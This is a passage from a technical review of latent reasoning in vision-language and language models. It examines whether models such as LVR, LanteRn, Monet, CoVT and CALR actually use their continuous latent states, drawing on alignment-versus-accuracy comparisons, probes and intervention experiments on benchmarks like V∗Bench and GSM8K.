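where L_text is the cross-entropy on the answer, vₜ is the vector of patch t, hₜ is the hidden state that predicts it and T is the number of patches. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1. The loss has the same form as the objective in the bypass argument, so a model could reproduce the patches perfectly and still answer without using them.

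During training, the model always reads the true preceding patches (teacher forcing). At inference it is given no box, so it feeds its own hidden states back, as Coconut does, for a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues also tried a learned stopping signal, but it often failed to end the latent steps.

Li and colleagues tested LVR on V∗Bench, which has 191 questions about small details in cluttered images. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.7% with eight latent steps and 79.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of five questions. LVR had a larger lead, 71.7% to 65.7%, on MMVP, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences between images. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter version further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the right format but set no targets for the latent states.

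### Five ways to train the same model

Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of LVR, all from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and each for 2,500 steps on Visual-CoT. N-LVR adds random noise to the patch vectors that the model reads in training but keeps the targets clean. D-LVR starts from the LVR model at step 1,500 and drops the squared-error loss for the last 1,000 steps. P-LVR-2 is trained progressively, first to reproduce the patches in a box enlarged by a factor of 1.5, then those in the original box. P-LVR-3 adds a stage without targets between these two.

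| Variant | Cosine similarity to target | V∗Bench | MMVP | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.555 | 70.2% | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| N-LVR | 0.556 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| D-LVR | 0.464 | 69.6% | 49.3% | 51.4% |
| P-LVR-2 | 0.777 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| P-LVR-3 | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.0% | 48.5% |

Across the five variants, the correlation between cosine similarity and V∗Bench accuracy is −0.94. Progressive training raised cosine similarity by about 40% and reduced the squared error from 3.79 to 1.55, but accuracy fell by 13 points. Squared error accounts for the length of the vectors, so the result doesn't depend on cosine similarity ignoring it.

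Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy also drops on the other two benchmarks. The drop is fairly clear on BLINK, a set of 697 questions about visual perception, where the progressive variants scored 5 to 6 points below LVR. MMVP provides little further evidence because its questions have two options and all five variants scored near chance.

### Probes and corrupted states

Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of test on V∗Bench to find out whether the models used their latent states. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the letter of the correct answer from a single hidden state. One probe used the last latent state the model fed back, and another used the state from which the model produced its answer. Second, they corrupted the latent states by zeroing them, adding noise at three strengths or swapping in states from another question. The table shows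 the probes' accuracy and, for three of the five corruptions, the change in the model's accuracy in percentage points.

| Variant | Probe at latent state | Probe at answer | Zeroed | Strongest noise | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 32.5% | 69.1% | −2.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| N-LVR | 41.9% | 66.0% | −2.6 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| D-LVR | 33.0% | 64.9% | −1.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| P-LVR-2 | 35.6% | 50.2% | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
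| P-LVR-3 | 34.6% | 48.7% | +2.1 | +3.1 | +2.6 |

No corruption changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, and P-LVR-3 did slightly better under all five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models largely bypass their latent states. In *LIFE-VLR*, Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in their own LVR model, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On 512 questions from another dataset, it scored 50.8% when they repeated its first latent state eight times, 48.8% when they used one from another image and 48.4% when they used zeros.

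These tests show that accuracy hardly depends on the content of the latent states. As in the chemistry experiment, individual answers may still have changed, and the model could get the same information from the input. Zeroing a latent state also doesn't necessarily reduce the attention its position receives. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in LanteRn, another visual model, answer tokens gave 0.24% of their attention to the model's own latent states but 1.43% to zeroed ones.

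The probes provide weaker evidence than the corruption tests. Zhang and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 25%, but A is the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing A would score 37%. Only the probe of N-LVR's latent state scored above 37%, by about one standard error. Even an ideal latent state might fail this test, because the image encoder produces the patch vectors without seeing the question. The vectors for a red helmet can encode "red" but not whether red is option B. A probe for the helmet's colour would be a fairer test of whether the latent state contains the visual evidence.

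The probe at the answer has the opposite problem, because it reads the state from which the model is about to produce a letter and so should do well whenever the model does. Its accuracy was 1 to 8 points below the model's own in every variant, and the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.98. Zhang and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, partly because the probe at the latent state doesn't follow the model's accuracy in the same way. But the latent state doesn't directly produce the answer, so we would expect this difference even if the answer probe were only recovering the model's output.

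Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between the two probes predicts how much a variant relies on its latent states. The gap correlated at −0.93 with the change in accuracy under the weakest noise, so variants with larger gaps tended to lose more accuracy. But most of the variation in the gap comes from the answer probe, which largely reflects accuracy. The accuracy changes also amount to at most five questions, and a less accurate model has more wrong answers that noise could correct by chance.

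The comparison between LVR and N-LVR is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that swapping states helped LVR and hurt N-LVR, although the two had almost identical cosine similarities. The changes were three questions in one direction and one in the other, and using different donor states moved the results by up to a point. They write in the introduction that zeroing also affects the two variants in opposite directions, but both lost 2.6 points in their results.

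### An effect through shared weights

If the latent states barely matter, they can't explain the 13-point difference between variants. Zhang and colleagues propose that the squared-error loss causes it by changing the model's shared weights. These weights process the image, the question and the latent states, so training them to reproduce patches also changes how the model handles everything else.

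The corruption results support the part of this account about the latent states' content. With zeroed states, LVR would score about 67.6%, P-LVR-2 55.5% and P-LVR-3 58.1%. At least 9 points of the difference therefore remain when every model receives the same vectors, so the models must differ in their weights or in how they process the latent positions.

The squared-error loss may not have caused the difference, because the progressive variants also have more stages and ran 16 latent steps per stage in these tests, while the others ran eight in total. Zeroing the states doesn't remove the extra positions. Length alone probably isn't responsible, since Lin and colleagues' LVR model scored 47.1% with 24 of its own latent states and 48.0% with ten. But LVR had not learned to produce several stages, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the progressive variants without the latent positions.

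A direct test would compare models that differ only in the weight on the squared error, including one trained with a weight of zero from the start. D-LVR comes closest, but it had already trained with this loss for 1,500 steps before dropping it. Dropping the loss lowered cosine similarity from 0.555 to 0.464 and led to one fewer correct answer on V∗Bench. This suggests that continuing to train with the loss after that point made little difference to accuracy.

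### What five models can establish

The five variants form two clusters, so the correlation of −0.94 between alignment and accuracy does not establish a steady decline in accuracy as alignment improves. Three variants have cosine similarities of about 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies near 70%, while the two progressive variants have cosine similarities of about 0.77 and identical accuracies of 57.1%. Labeling each variant only as progressive or not gives a correlation with accuracy of −0.99. Anything else that distinguishes the progressive variants would therefore explain the results at least as well as cosine similarity does.

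Within the clusters there is no sign of an inverse relationship. Among the three non-progressive variants the correlation is +0.73, but this isn't evidence for a positive relationship, because their scores differ by at most four questions. With 191 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single score is about 3.3 points. The 13-point drop is too large to dismiss as this kind of sampling error, but the differences among the three non-progressive variants are well within it.

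Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are only descriptive because they rest on five points. They simulated new V∗Bench scores for each variant and got a 95% interval of −0.987 to −0.611 for the correlation. They conclude that the relationship is monotonic, meaning that it runs in one direction throughout, but accuracy in their data rises slightly with cosine similarity before it falls. The interval accounts for a different sample of questions, but not for different variants or new training runs. Each variant was trained with only one random seed, and the five are not independent because D-LVR shares its first 1,500 steps with LVR.

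Results for LVR suggest how much a score can vary. For the 3-billion-parameter model on V∗Bench, Li and colleagues reported 64.9% to 66.5%, depending on the number of latent steps, Lin and colleagues reported 66.5%, and Zhang and colleagues reported 70.2%. Differences in evaluation software may explain some of this gap, but it is larger than any difference among the three non-progressive variants. Zhang and colleagues list their use of a single base model and a single training set among their limitations, and say that repeated runs could change the scores.

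The cosine similarities also don't describe the latent states the models used on the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured them on held-out Visual-CoT examples under teacher forcing, with the true preceding patches as input. This could favour the progressive variants. By the time they predict the patches in the original box, they have already received every patch in a larger box around it, so they have fewer candidates to choose from.

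Alignment is much weaker when models feed back their own states than under teacher forcing. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found average cosine similarities of 0.29 on Visual-CoT and 0.21 on BLINK in a 7-billion-parameter LVR model. When they supplied the true vectors for the first eight of 16 positions, the averages rose to 0.66 and 0.61. The supplied vectors have a similarity of 1 by definition, so the other eight averaged only about 0.32 and 0.23.

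Zhang and colleagues' experiment is still a good reason to avoid judging a model by cosine similarity under teacher forcing, a practice they describe as common in this field. Their best-aligned models were clearly less accurate on V∗Bench, and D-LVR kept its accuracy while its alignment fell. Better alignment doesn't always come with better accuracy, but five models in two clusters aren't enough to establish that improving one generally harms the other.

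### Cases where alignment helped

Lin and colleagues later improved a trained LVR model's accuracy by shifting its latent states towards the features of the relevant image region as it ran. Accuracy rose by up to 1.4 points, and shifts in random directions or towards features of the wrong image did not match this gain. The gain is small, was measured on only 512 questions, and required someone to mark the right region in advance.

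They also trained LVR to keep its latent states within the space spanned by the region's features, a looser requirement than matching a particular patch. They combined this with a shift towards the image patches the model attended to most, which needs no marked region. Together, these changes raised accuracy on V∗Bench from 66.5% to 70.2% and improved results on the other four benchmarks in the comparison.

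Xiao and colleagues applied a visual loss during reinforcement learning, when the model generates its own latent states. With reinforcement learning alone, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4% on five benchmarks. Adding a loss that increased the cosine similarity between its latent states and the relevant visual features raised the average to 61.5%. The average rose to 62.5% when the loss also penalised similarity to features from other images, and to 63.6% when it gave more weight to the latent states that the correct answer attended to more than wrong answers did. These scores varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between training runs.

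The model with the full visual loss also relied more on its latent states. Xiao and colleagues edited images so that the correct answer changed, then gave the model one version of an image while inserting the latent states from the other. This raised the share of answers that matched the inserted states by 5.8 points in the ordinary LVR model and by 46.8 points in the model with the full visual loss.

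## What happens when visual targets carry little the model needs

Training latent states to match visual features can fail for three reasons. The target may add nothing to what the model already gets from the image, the model may be unable to predict the target, or the part of the model that reads the latent state may not use it even when it would help. Giving the model the true target in place of its own latent state helps separate these causes. If accuracy jumps, the target is useful and the model can use it, so the problem is that the model predicts it poorly. If accuracy stays the same, either the target adds nothing or the model doesn't use it, and telling which requires different training data.

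### Replacing the latent states of four models

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* applies this test to LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet. All four learn to match features of a helper image, usually a crop of the original, but they compute the targets differently. LVR takes its patch vectors from the full image, while LanteRn encodes the crop separately and averages its features into a few vectors. ILVR generates several blocks of latent states per answer and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of itself. Monet uses the hidden states of a teacher that is given the crop.

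The researchers first replaced the latent states with zeros, random noise or the features of a region from an unrelated image, or skipped them. On BLINK and V∗Bench, for every model, at least one of these four changes kept accuracy within two points of normal or raised it. Picking the best of four noisy scores makes this result more likely, but the features from an unrelated image, which most resemble the models' normal input, changed accuracy by only −4 to +2 points. Luo and colleagues report similar insensitivity in their probes.

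### Supplying the true targets

The researchers then supplied the true targets on Visual-CoT, the dataset used to train LVR, LanteRn and Monet. They tested LanteRn and Monet both before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Own latent states | True targets | Unrelated region | Latent steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| LVR | 73% | 77% | 73% | 78% |
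| LanteRn | 78% | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| LanteRn, after RL | 83% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Monet | 76% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Monet, after RL | 83% | 86% | 81% | 83% |

Giving the models the true targets raised accuracy by at most 4 points, so even perfect predictions would have helped them little. LVR did slightly better with no latent steps than with true targets. Five of the six versions did better with the right region than with an unrelated one, by 1 to 5 points, so content may have a small effect.

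To test whether the targets were useful at all, the researchers retrained LanteRn after removing questions that a large model could answer without the image. They also trained a version with placeholder tokens and no visual loss. Both scored 79%, even though LanteRn received the true target crops during the test, so the crops had not made the task easier. This is plausible because a crop shows part of an image that the model can already see. It adds only where to look, which the model could apparently work out without it.

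### Training data in which the targets help

The researchers blanked out the relevant region of each input image but still computed the target from the original region. A LanteRn model trained on these images scored 75% with true targets, 61% with features from an unrelated region and 59% with zeros or noise. The placeholder version also scored 59%. A model can therefore learn to use visual latent states when it can't get the information elsewhere, although in this experiment it had no way to predict the target from its input.

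A second dataset avoids this problem. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation. The model has to apply the same rotation to another shape and choose the result from four options. The researchers trained LanteRn on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 400.

| Latent states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True targets | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Targets from another puzzle | 30% |
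| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholder version, trained without targets | 34% |

In this case the target is useful and the reader uses it, but the model can't produce it. The model's own latent states worked no better than placeholders.

The test may be easier than it looks. In the example puzzle, the helper image's label matches the correct answer, which is the second shape after the required rotation. A reader given that target only has to find the matching option, so the result doesn't show that it could continue from an intermediate step. LanteRn's training also gave the reader true targets, so it had little practice with imperfect ones. FLaRe's direct accuracy improved when its developers added such practice.

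### Predicted states that resemble one another

To see how far the predictions were from their targets, the researchers ranked the targets for 300 Visual-CoT questions by cosine similarity to each prediction. The correct target came first for 0.3% to 3.3% of questions (0.3% by chance) and in the top ten for 5.7% to 10% (3.3% by chance). The next table shows the average similarity between different questions' latent states.

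| Model | Between predictions | Between true targets |
|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LanteRn, rotation puzzles | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The predictions have collapsed into a narrow region. In at least 99% of comparisons, a prediction was closer to another question's prediction than to its own target. Monet's targets are also nearly identical, so its collapse may begin with the teacher.

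The paper attributes part of the collapse to errors that build up as a model feeds its predictions back. LVR's seventh latent state had a similarity of 0.43 to its target when the model generated the first six, and 0.48 when those six were replaced with their true targets. But the first latent state, which earlier errors can't affect, also scored only 0.48. Squared error probably matters more, because it encourages the model to average the regions an annotator might have marked, and these averages may look much alike across questions. The paper does not test this explanation.

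In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar collapse in Monet, LVR and Mirage, which compresses helper images into a few latent states. They used causal mediation analysis to test whether the input affects the latent states and whether those states affect the answer. To test the first link, they ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and Mirage on route-planning problems. Latent states at the same position were highly similar across questions and, for Monet and LVR, across kinds of task. Within a single answer, LVR's states became nearly identical from the second step and Monet's by the fifth, while the hidden states of written reasoning stayed much more varied.

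LVR's predictions picked out the correct target about ten times as often as chance, so the latent states respond somewhat to the input, though Li and colleagues conclude that they barely do.

Their tests of the second link are more direct. Giving Monet the same fixed vector at every latent position, for every question, raised its accuracy by 0.5 points on V∗Bench but lowered it by 1.0 on HRBench-4K (a test of fine detail in large images) and by 0.7 on a set of real-world images. On route planning, Mirage scored 77.0% normally and 76.2% when its latent vectors were replaced with random ones of the same mean and spread. Near-zero vectors cut its score to 35.5% by making it repeat itself, which is another case of an unfamiliar input disrupting the output.

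### Describing the helper image in words

Li and colleagues also built a text-based alternative, CapImagine. They had another model describe what each helper image in Monet's 125,000 training examples showed, such as the contents of a crop or a number highlighted in a chart. After filtering out flawed examples, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 17,000. They trained two control models on the same 17,000 examples, one with Monet's latent training and one with a single placeholder token instead of each description.

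| Model | V∗Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, all examples | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| Monet, 17,000 examples | 79.6% | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| Placeholders, 17,000 examples | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% |
| CapImagine, 17,000 examples | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% |

CapImagine beat Monet on all three tests, but much of its lead remained without the descriptions. With the same data, the placeholder model scored 2 to 3 points higher than Monet. The descriptions added another 3 points on V∗Bench, or six questions, and at most 1 point on the other two tests. They helped more on jigsaw questions, raising accuracy from 59.3% to 64.7%. These results are better evidence against Monet's latent training than for imagining in words.

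CapImagine's answers do depend on its written reasoning. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite that reasoning to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V∗Bench fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This is a harsher test than giving Monet a fixed vector, because the fixed vector does not support a particular wrong answer.

### Matching features or reconstructing an output

*Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (CoVT; Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains latent states using specialised vision models that outline objects, estimate depth or detect edges, rather than using crops as targets. It compares two losses. The first, direct feature matching, minimises the squared error between the latent states and the vision model's internal features. The second feeds the latent states to the vision model's decoder and compares the resulting outlines or depth map with those the vision model normally produces.

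| Target and loss | BLINK | RealWorldQA | MMVP | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, feature matching | 55.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |
| Outlines, decoder | 57.4% | 71.1% | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Depth, feature matching | 54.2% | 70.5% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Depth, decoder | 56.4% | 71.5% | 58.7% | 71.9% |

The decoder loss did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Qin and colleagues say that feature matching loses perceptual detail. The decoder loss probably also helps by penalising only errors that change the outlines or the depth map, so the latent state can take any form the decoder can use.

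Like SIM-CoT's decoder loss, this one tests whether a decoder can use the latent state, not whether the language model uses it to answer.

Even as a test of content, the loss is weaker than it seems, because the decoder also receives the vision model's features of the image. CoVT computes each depth map as

D = softmax(T Fᵀ),

where T is a latent state and F contains the image features. In principle, the same T could extract depth from every image. The depth map would then be accurate although the latent state contained nothing about the particular image.

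The visual losses improved accuracy. On CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement, a model trained with outline, depth and general image-feature targets scored 80.0%, compared with 76.6% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 75.7% for one given 16 extra tokens but no visual loss. The gain over fine-tuning was about 4 points on HRBench-4K, but only half a point on BLINK and V∗Bench. These comparisons don't show whether the gain comes from the latent states or from changes to the shared weights.

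*Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) tried to test whether CoVT's answers use the visual content of its latent tokens by replacing those tokens at test time. Random vectors with the same mean and spread lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on both halves of CV-Bench, while zeros lowered it by 12 and 17 points. However, the test replaced only the tokens' input embeddings, which, like RecGPT-V3's, are the same for every input. It therefore shows that CoVT depends on the interface, but doesn't show whether its answers use the visual content.

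Zhang and colleagues also trained their own models to judge which of several marked points in a photograph is closest to the camera. A detailed depth map would answer this question, so a failure to benefit from depth information is harder to attribute to an unhelpful target. With depth represented as continuous vectors, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 68.6% using its own predictions, 67.7% with the true vectors and 67.2% with random ones. With discrete codes, the corresponding scores were 71.2%, 80.6% and 51.3%, so the model clearly used the codes. But it had 100 codes and only four continuous vectors, and those four may have been too coarse to compare nearby points. LLaVA-13B, with 64 continuous vectors, also gained almost nothing from the true ones.

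### What the latent steps do contribute

Latent steps can still help when their content matters little. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the latent states from the two marker tokens that open and close each latent block. They tested two training stages each of ILVR, Monet and their own method, MVH. MVH's targets combine an average over the whole image, averages over nine regions, and ten patches relevant to the question. Its latent states had collapsed less than those of the other two methods, with an average similarity of 0.68 across questions.

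Replacing the latent states' content changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. When the states were swapped for those from another question, the models gave that question's answer in 5% to 13% of cases. Guo and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but the result is consistent with no transfer, because a model unaffected by the swap would choose that answer only by mistake, about 10% of the time.

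Disabling latent reasoning completely, by contrast, lowered average accuracy by up to 13 points. Guo and colleagues looked at the questions that each model solved with latent reasoning but missed without it. When they kept the two markers and removed everything between them, the MVH and ILVR models still solved 78% to 100% of these questions on each benchmark. Monet solved a smaller share, although some of its results are based on only two questions. The markers seem to act as control signals. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 38 to 65 points in three of the six versions, mostly because the models kept opening new latent blocks and never finished.

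Latent steps may also help a model to focus. In MVH and ILVR, attention to the image was more concentrated during latent steps than while the model wrote its answer. Guo and colleagues disabled latent reasoning and imposed the more concentrated pattern on the answer tokens, which recovered 36% to 47% of the questions that only latent reasoning had solved. An equally concentrated pattern over random locations recovered 33% to 42%, which was not reliably lower. Random guessing among the four options would have recovered about 25%. Directing attention to the correct patches recovered 49% to 60%, so attending to the right place does seem to help, but the models' own latent steps did not clearly provide that information.

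## How CALR ties what a latent state contains to how it is used

The visual models discussed so far learned to match features that their answers mostly did not use. Wei and colleagues developed CALR to prevent this by training latent states through a reader that never receives the question. The method starts from pictures of written solutions because a vision encoder can compress a lot of text into a few vectors. For example, the model in *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) recovers more than ten text tokens for each vision token it receives.

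### Two systems with opposite failures

RoT and DLR-SFT, the two systems whose readers Wei and colleagues found to ignore latent content, also learn from images of written solutions. For RoT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew each solution as a single line of text and used a frozen vision encoder's features of that image as targets (*Render-of-Thought*). In the first stage of training, a small network on top of a frozen language model learns to produce these features, using a squared-error loss and a loss on the answer. The second stage drops the squared-error loss and trains the language model on the answer alone. The question stays visible in both stages.

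*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DLR, which replaces continuous vectors with codes from a vocabulary of 10,000. The model learns by ordinary next-token prediction to write a problem's codes, about six on average, and then the answer. DLR-SFT is the version before reinforcement learning.

The table shows accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems when Wei and colleagues changed what the answering stage received.

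| System | Unchanged | Latents from another problem | Same latents for every problem | Random latents | No latents | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43% | 42% | 43% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| DLR-SFT | 53% | 53% | 53% | 52% | 51% | 1% |

RoT thus shows interface dependence without content dependence. After a swap, 98% of its individual answers also stayed the same. Wang, Li and colleagues had noticed that RoT's later latent states become almost identical, and suggested that the early ones hold the reasoning while the rest keep it available. The swaps replaced the early states as well, so this explanation doesn't fit. RoT also scored only 1.9% when it stopped after eight latent states instead of 32, far below the 26.2% of a model trained to answer directly. Its accuracy seems to depend more on the number of states than on their content. However, the second stage has no squared-error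 loss, so RoT's final states may have drifted from their targets, and it isn't a clear example of well-matched features going unused.

DLR-SFT bypasses its codes, although they contain part of the solution. Wei and colleagues decoded them into text without showing the decoder the question. The text contained 53% of the arithmetic steps in the problem's reference solution, but only 13% of those in another problem's solution. In Mia's case, the codes might decode to "4 × 3 = 12", yet the model would still answer 8 if it received codes from a problem about train times instead. DLR-SFT solved 51% of the problems even with no codes, about twice the usual score of a model trained to answer directly. Learning to predict the codes may have made the model better at answering from the question, because both tasks share weights.

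Chang, Liu and colleagues describe the codes as "a reliable causal carrier of the computation graph", but their evidence is decoded text. In one example, about the income from a lemon tree, the decoded reasoning multiplies the wrong numbers and the model still answers correctly. They attribute this to noise in the decoding, though a model that ignored its codes would produce the same mismatch. Reinforcement learning may have made the codes matter more, since stopping the later version after four codes lowered its average accuracy by 12.4 points. Wei and colleagues tested only the earlier version.

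### Two requirements and a gap between them

From these failures, Wei and colleagues derive two requirements. Let G(x) be the latent states for question x, and ∅ their absence. Let ĉ(z) be the text that a fixed decoder recovers from z without the question, and T(x, y) the set of valid derivations of answer y. The requirements are

C1: p(· | x, G(x)) ≠ p(· | x, ∅)

C2: ĉ(G(x)) ∈ T(x, y).

By their account, RoT meets C1 but not C2, and DLR-SFT fails C1. C1 requires only that removing the latent states change the answer distribution, which is why RoT's interchangeable states meet it. Under a literal reading, even DLR-SFT meets C1 on the questions where removing the codes changed the answer.

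A system could meet both requirements even if the content of its latent states had no effect on its answers. This would happen if the states decoded to perfect solutions but the reader, like RoT's, needed only some latent state, not a particular one. Requiring the answer distribution to change when G(x) is replaced with another problem's G(x′) would rule this out. Lu and colleagues, who ran the chemistry swaps, point out that this condition is stronger than dependence on the presence of latent states. Wei and colleagues left it out of their definition but did test it on CALR.

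### Reference latents, a frozen reader and a generator

CALR's training begins with the written solutions. A frozen encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a later model in the same series, turns a picture of each solution into 256 feature vectors. A small network called the resampler then compresses these into 32 reference latents. To decide how much of the page each latent covers, it scores every feature vector by how unusual it is:

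aᵢ = ½ Σⱼ ((Vᵢⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)²,

where Vᵢⱼ is entry j of vector i, and μⱼ and σⱼ are that entry's mean and standard deviation across the training pages. The resampler cuts the page into 32 stretches with roughly equal total scores, so dense text gets more latents than blank space. It trains on how well DeepSeek-OCR2's frozen decoder can transcribe the whole solution from all 32 latents, and the matching passage from each one alone. The transcriptions had a character similarity of 99.1% to the originals, compared with 95.3% when every latent covered an equal stretch.

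Wei and colleagues next train a reader, made up of the base vision-language model and a small set of added weights (an adapter). It receives the reference latents without the question and learns to answer and to write out the solution. They then freeze the reader, which answers 96.7% of problems correctly from the reference latents and 0.5% from a blank page. With the reference latents, it mostly reads the answer rather than working it out, because a complete solution normally includes the answer.

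Only then does the generator learn to produce latent states z from the question. Its loss is

−log p_R(y | z) − η log p_R(c | z) − λ log p_D(c | z),

where p_R is the frozen reader, p_D is the frozen DeepSeek-OCR2 decoder, y is the answer, c is the written solution, and η and λ are weights. Gradients pass through the reader and the decoder into z, and from there into the generator.

None of CALR's three loss terms measures the distance between z and the reference latents. The references determine which states the reader has learned to interpret, but the generator can produce any states from which the reader and decoder recover the right text. FLaRe's generator instead learns to match an encoder's codes. CALR's answer term is a functional criterion, and its other two terms test whether the solution can be recovered, much as SIM-CoT's decoder does.

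The generator first learns to produce all 32 latent states at once. In a second phase, it produces them in four blocks of eight, and each block takes the earlier ones as input. Wei and colleagues hide the question from the later blocks half the time, which forces information about the problem to pass from block to block.

### Why hiding the question closes the bypass

The bypass argument depends on the reader receiving the question. Without the question, a reader that ignored z would give every problem the same distribution over answers, and could at best favour the most common ones. To lower the loss on Mia's problem, the generator has to produce latent states from which the reader can get 8. The reader's weights are frozen during this phase, so it can't become less sensitive to z.

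This guarantees that useful latent states carry information about the answer, but not that they carry the steps. The generator could work out the 8 internally and store nothing else. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) discuss the same problem for written reasoning in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer from its chain of thought alone, and it solved 57.1% of GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. Across several tasks, corrupting the reasoning generally reduced the probability of the correct answer more when the question was hidden. They argue that the model can't reliably finish a hard problem while reading it, so it uses the text to reason rather than to store an answer. CALR's derivation losses guard against this problem more directly by requiring the steps to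 be recoverable from z, though they don't require the answer to depend on those steps.

### One model for both jobs

CALR has two versions. In the decoupled version, the frozen reader gives the final answer without receiving the question. In the unified version, the vision-language model that generates the latent states also gives the answer, using a second adapter as an internal reader, and the question is available at inference. This second adapter starts as a copy of the frozen reader's adapter and continues to train. Wei and colleagues withhold the question from it on every example in the first epoch, on half in the second and on 30% after that. The frozen reader supervises the generator throughout.

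*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) does something similar with images. In its first training stage, the answer can attend to the question and the latent tokens but not to the image. The second stage makes the image visible again. With both methods, the finished model can use the bypass again, so testing is needed to show whether it does.

### Accuracy and ablations

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. All the methods trained on GSM8K-style problems, and the other three test sets measure how well they transfer.

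| Method | Average reasoning length on GSM8K | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 127 tokens | 81.2% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| No reasoning | 0 | 26.2% | 9.5% | 70.0% | 85.6% |
| RoT | 32 latents | 37.8% | 14.1% | 72.7% | 97.2% |
| DLR-SFT | 6.3 codes | 48.0% | 14.7% | 68.7% | 97.8% |
| DLR after reinforcement learning | 6.5 codes | 63.3% | 18.3% | 72.7% | 98.3% |
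| CALR, decoupled | 32 latents | 62.1% | 16.1% | 76.6% | 98.8% |
| CALR, unified | 32 latents | 63.8% | 16.8% | 77.4% | 99.7% |

With the same number of latent states, CALR beats RoT by 26 points on GSM8K. CALR also trained for longer, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the question. After reinforcement learning, DLR does about as well as CALR on GSM8K with a fifth as many latent tokens.

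CALR scores 17 points below written reasoning on GSM8K and 37 points below it on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers. In Chang, Liu and colleagues' tests on the MATH-500 competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter CALR model scored 55.7%, compared with 69.4% for written reasoning. The 2-billion-parameter CALR model scored 34.6%, compared with 29.2% for written reasoning, even though CALR's reader and generator were trained only on grade-school problems.

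Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the unified version's training. Every variant below keeps the internal reader.

| Training of the generator | Supervision from the frozen reader | Question sometimes hidden from the internal reader | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents at once | no | no | 39.7% |
| All latents at once | yes | no | 46.8% |
| All latents at once | yes | yes | 52.2% |
| Then in blocks | not in this phase | not in this phase | 53.7% |
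| Then in blocks | not in this phase | yes | 56.3% |
| Then in blocks | yes | yes | 63.8% |

With neither safeguard, accuracy is close to RoT's. The frozen reader adds 7 points in the first phase and 7.5 in the second, and hiding the question from the internal reader adds 5.4 and 2.6. This is good evidence that training through a question-blind reader improves accuracy. It doesn't show which of that reader's two tasks is responsible, since no variant keeps the answer loss while dropping the derivation loss. The gain from generating in blocks may also come partly from three more epochs of training.

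### Interventions on the trained model

The unified model did not return to the bypass. On the same 300 problems, it scored 64.3% normally and 1.4% when its latent states were swapped for another problem's, even though the right question was still visible. Only 1.3% of its answers stayed the same after the swap. Accuracy also fell below 2% when the researchers gave every problem the same states, used random ones or removed them. When they hid the question and kept the latent states, accuracy was 61.9%. The answer therefore depends on the content of the latent states, which is nearly sufficient without the question.

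CALR depends on its latent states because of how it was trained, not because the problems require them. A model trained to answer directly solves 26.2% of GSM8K, whereas CALR without latent states solves almost none of it, so its internal reader never learned to answer from the question alone.

Attention and gradients would have been misleading measures of how the models use their latent states. The gradient of the answer loss with respect to the latent states, divided by its gradient with respect to the question, was about four times as large for RoT as for CALR. Yet RoT's answers did not depend on which problem the states came from.

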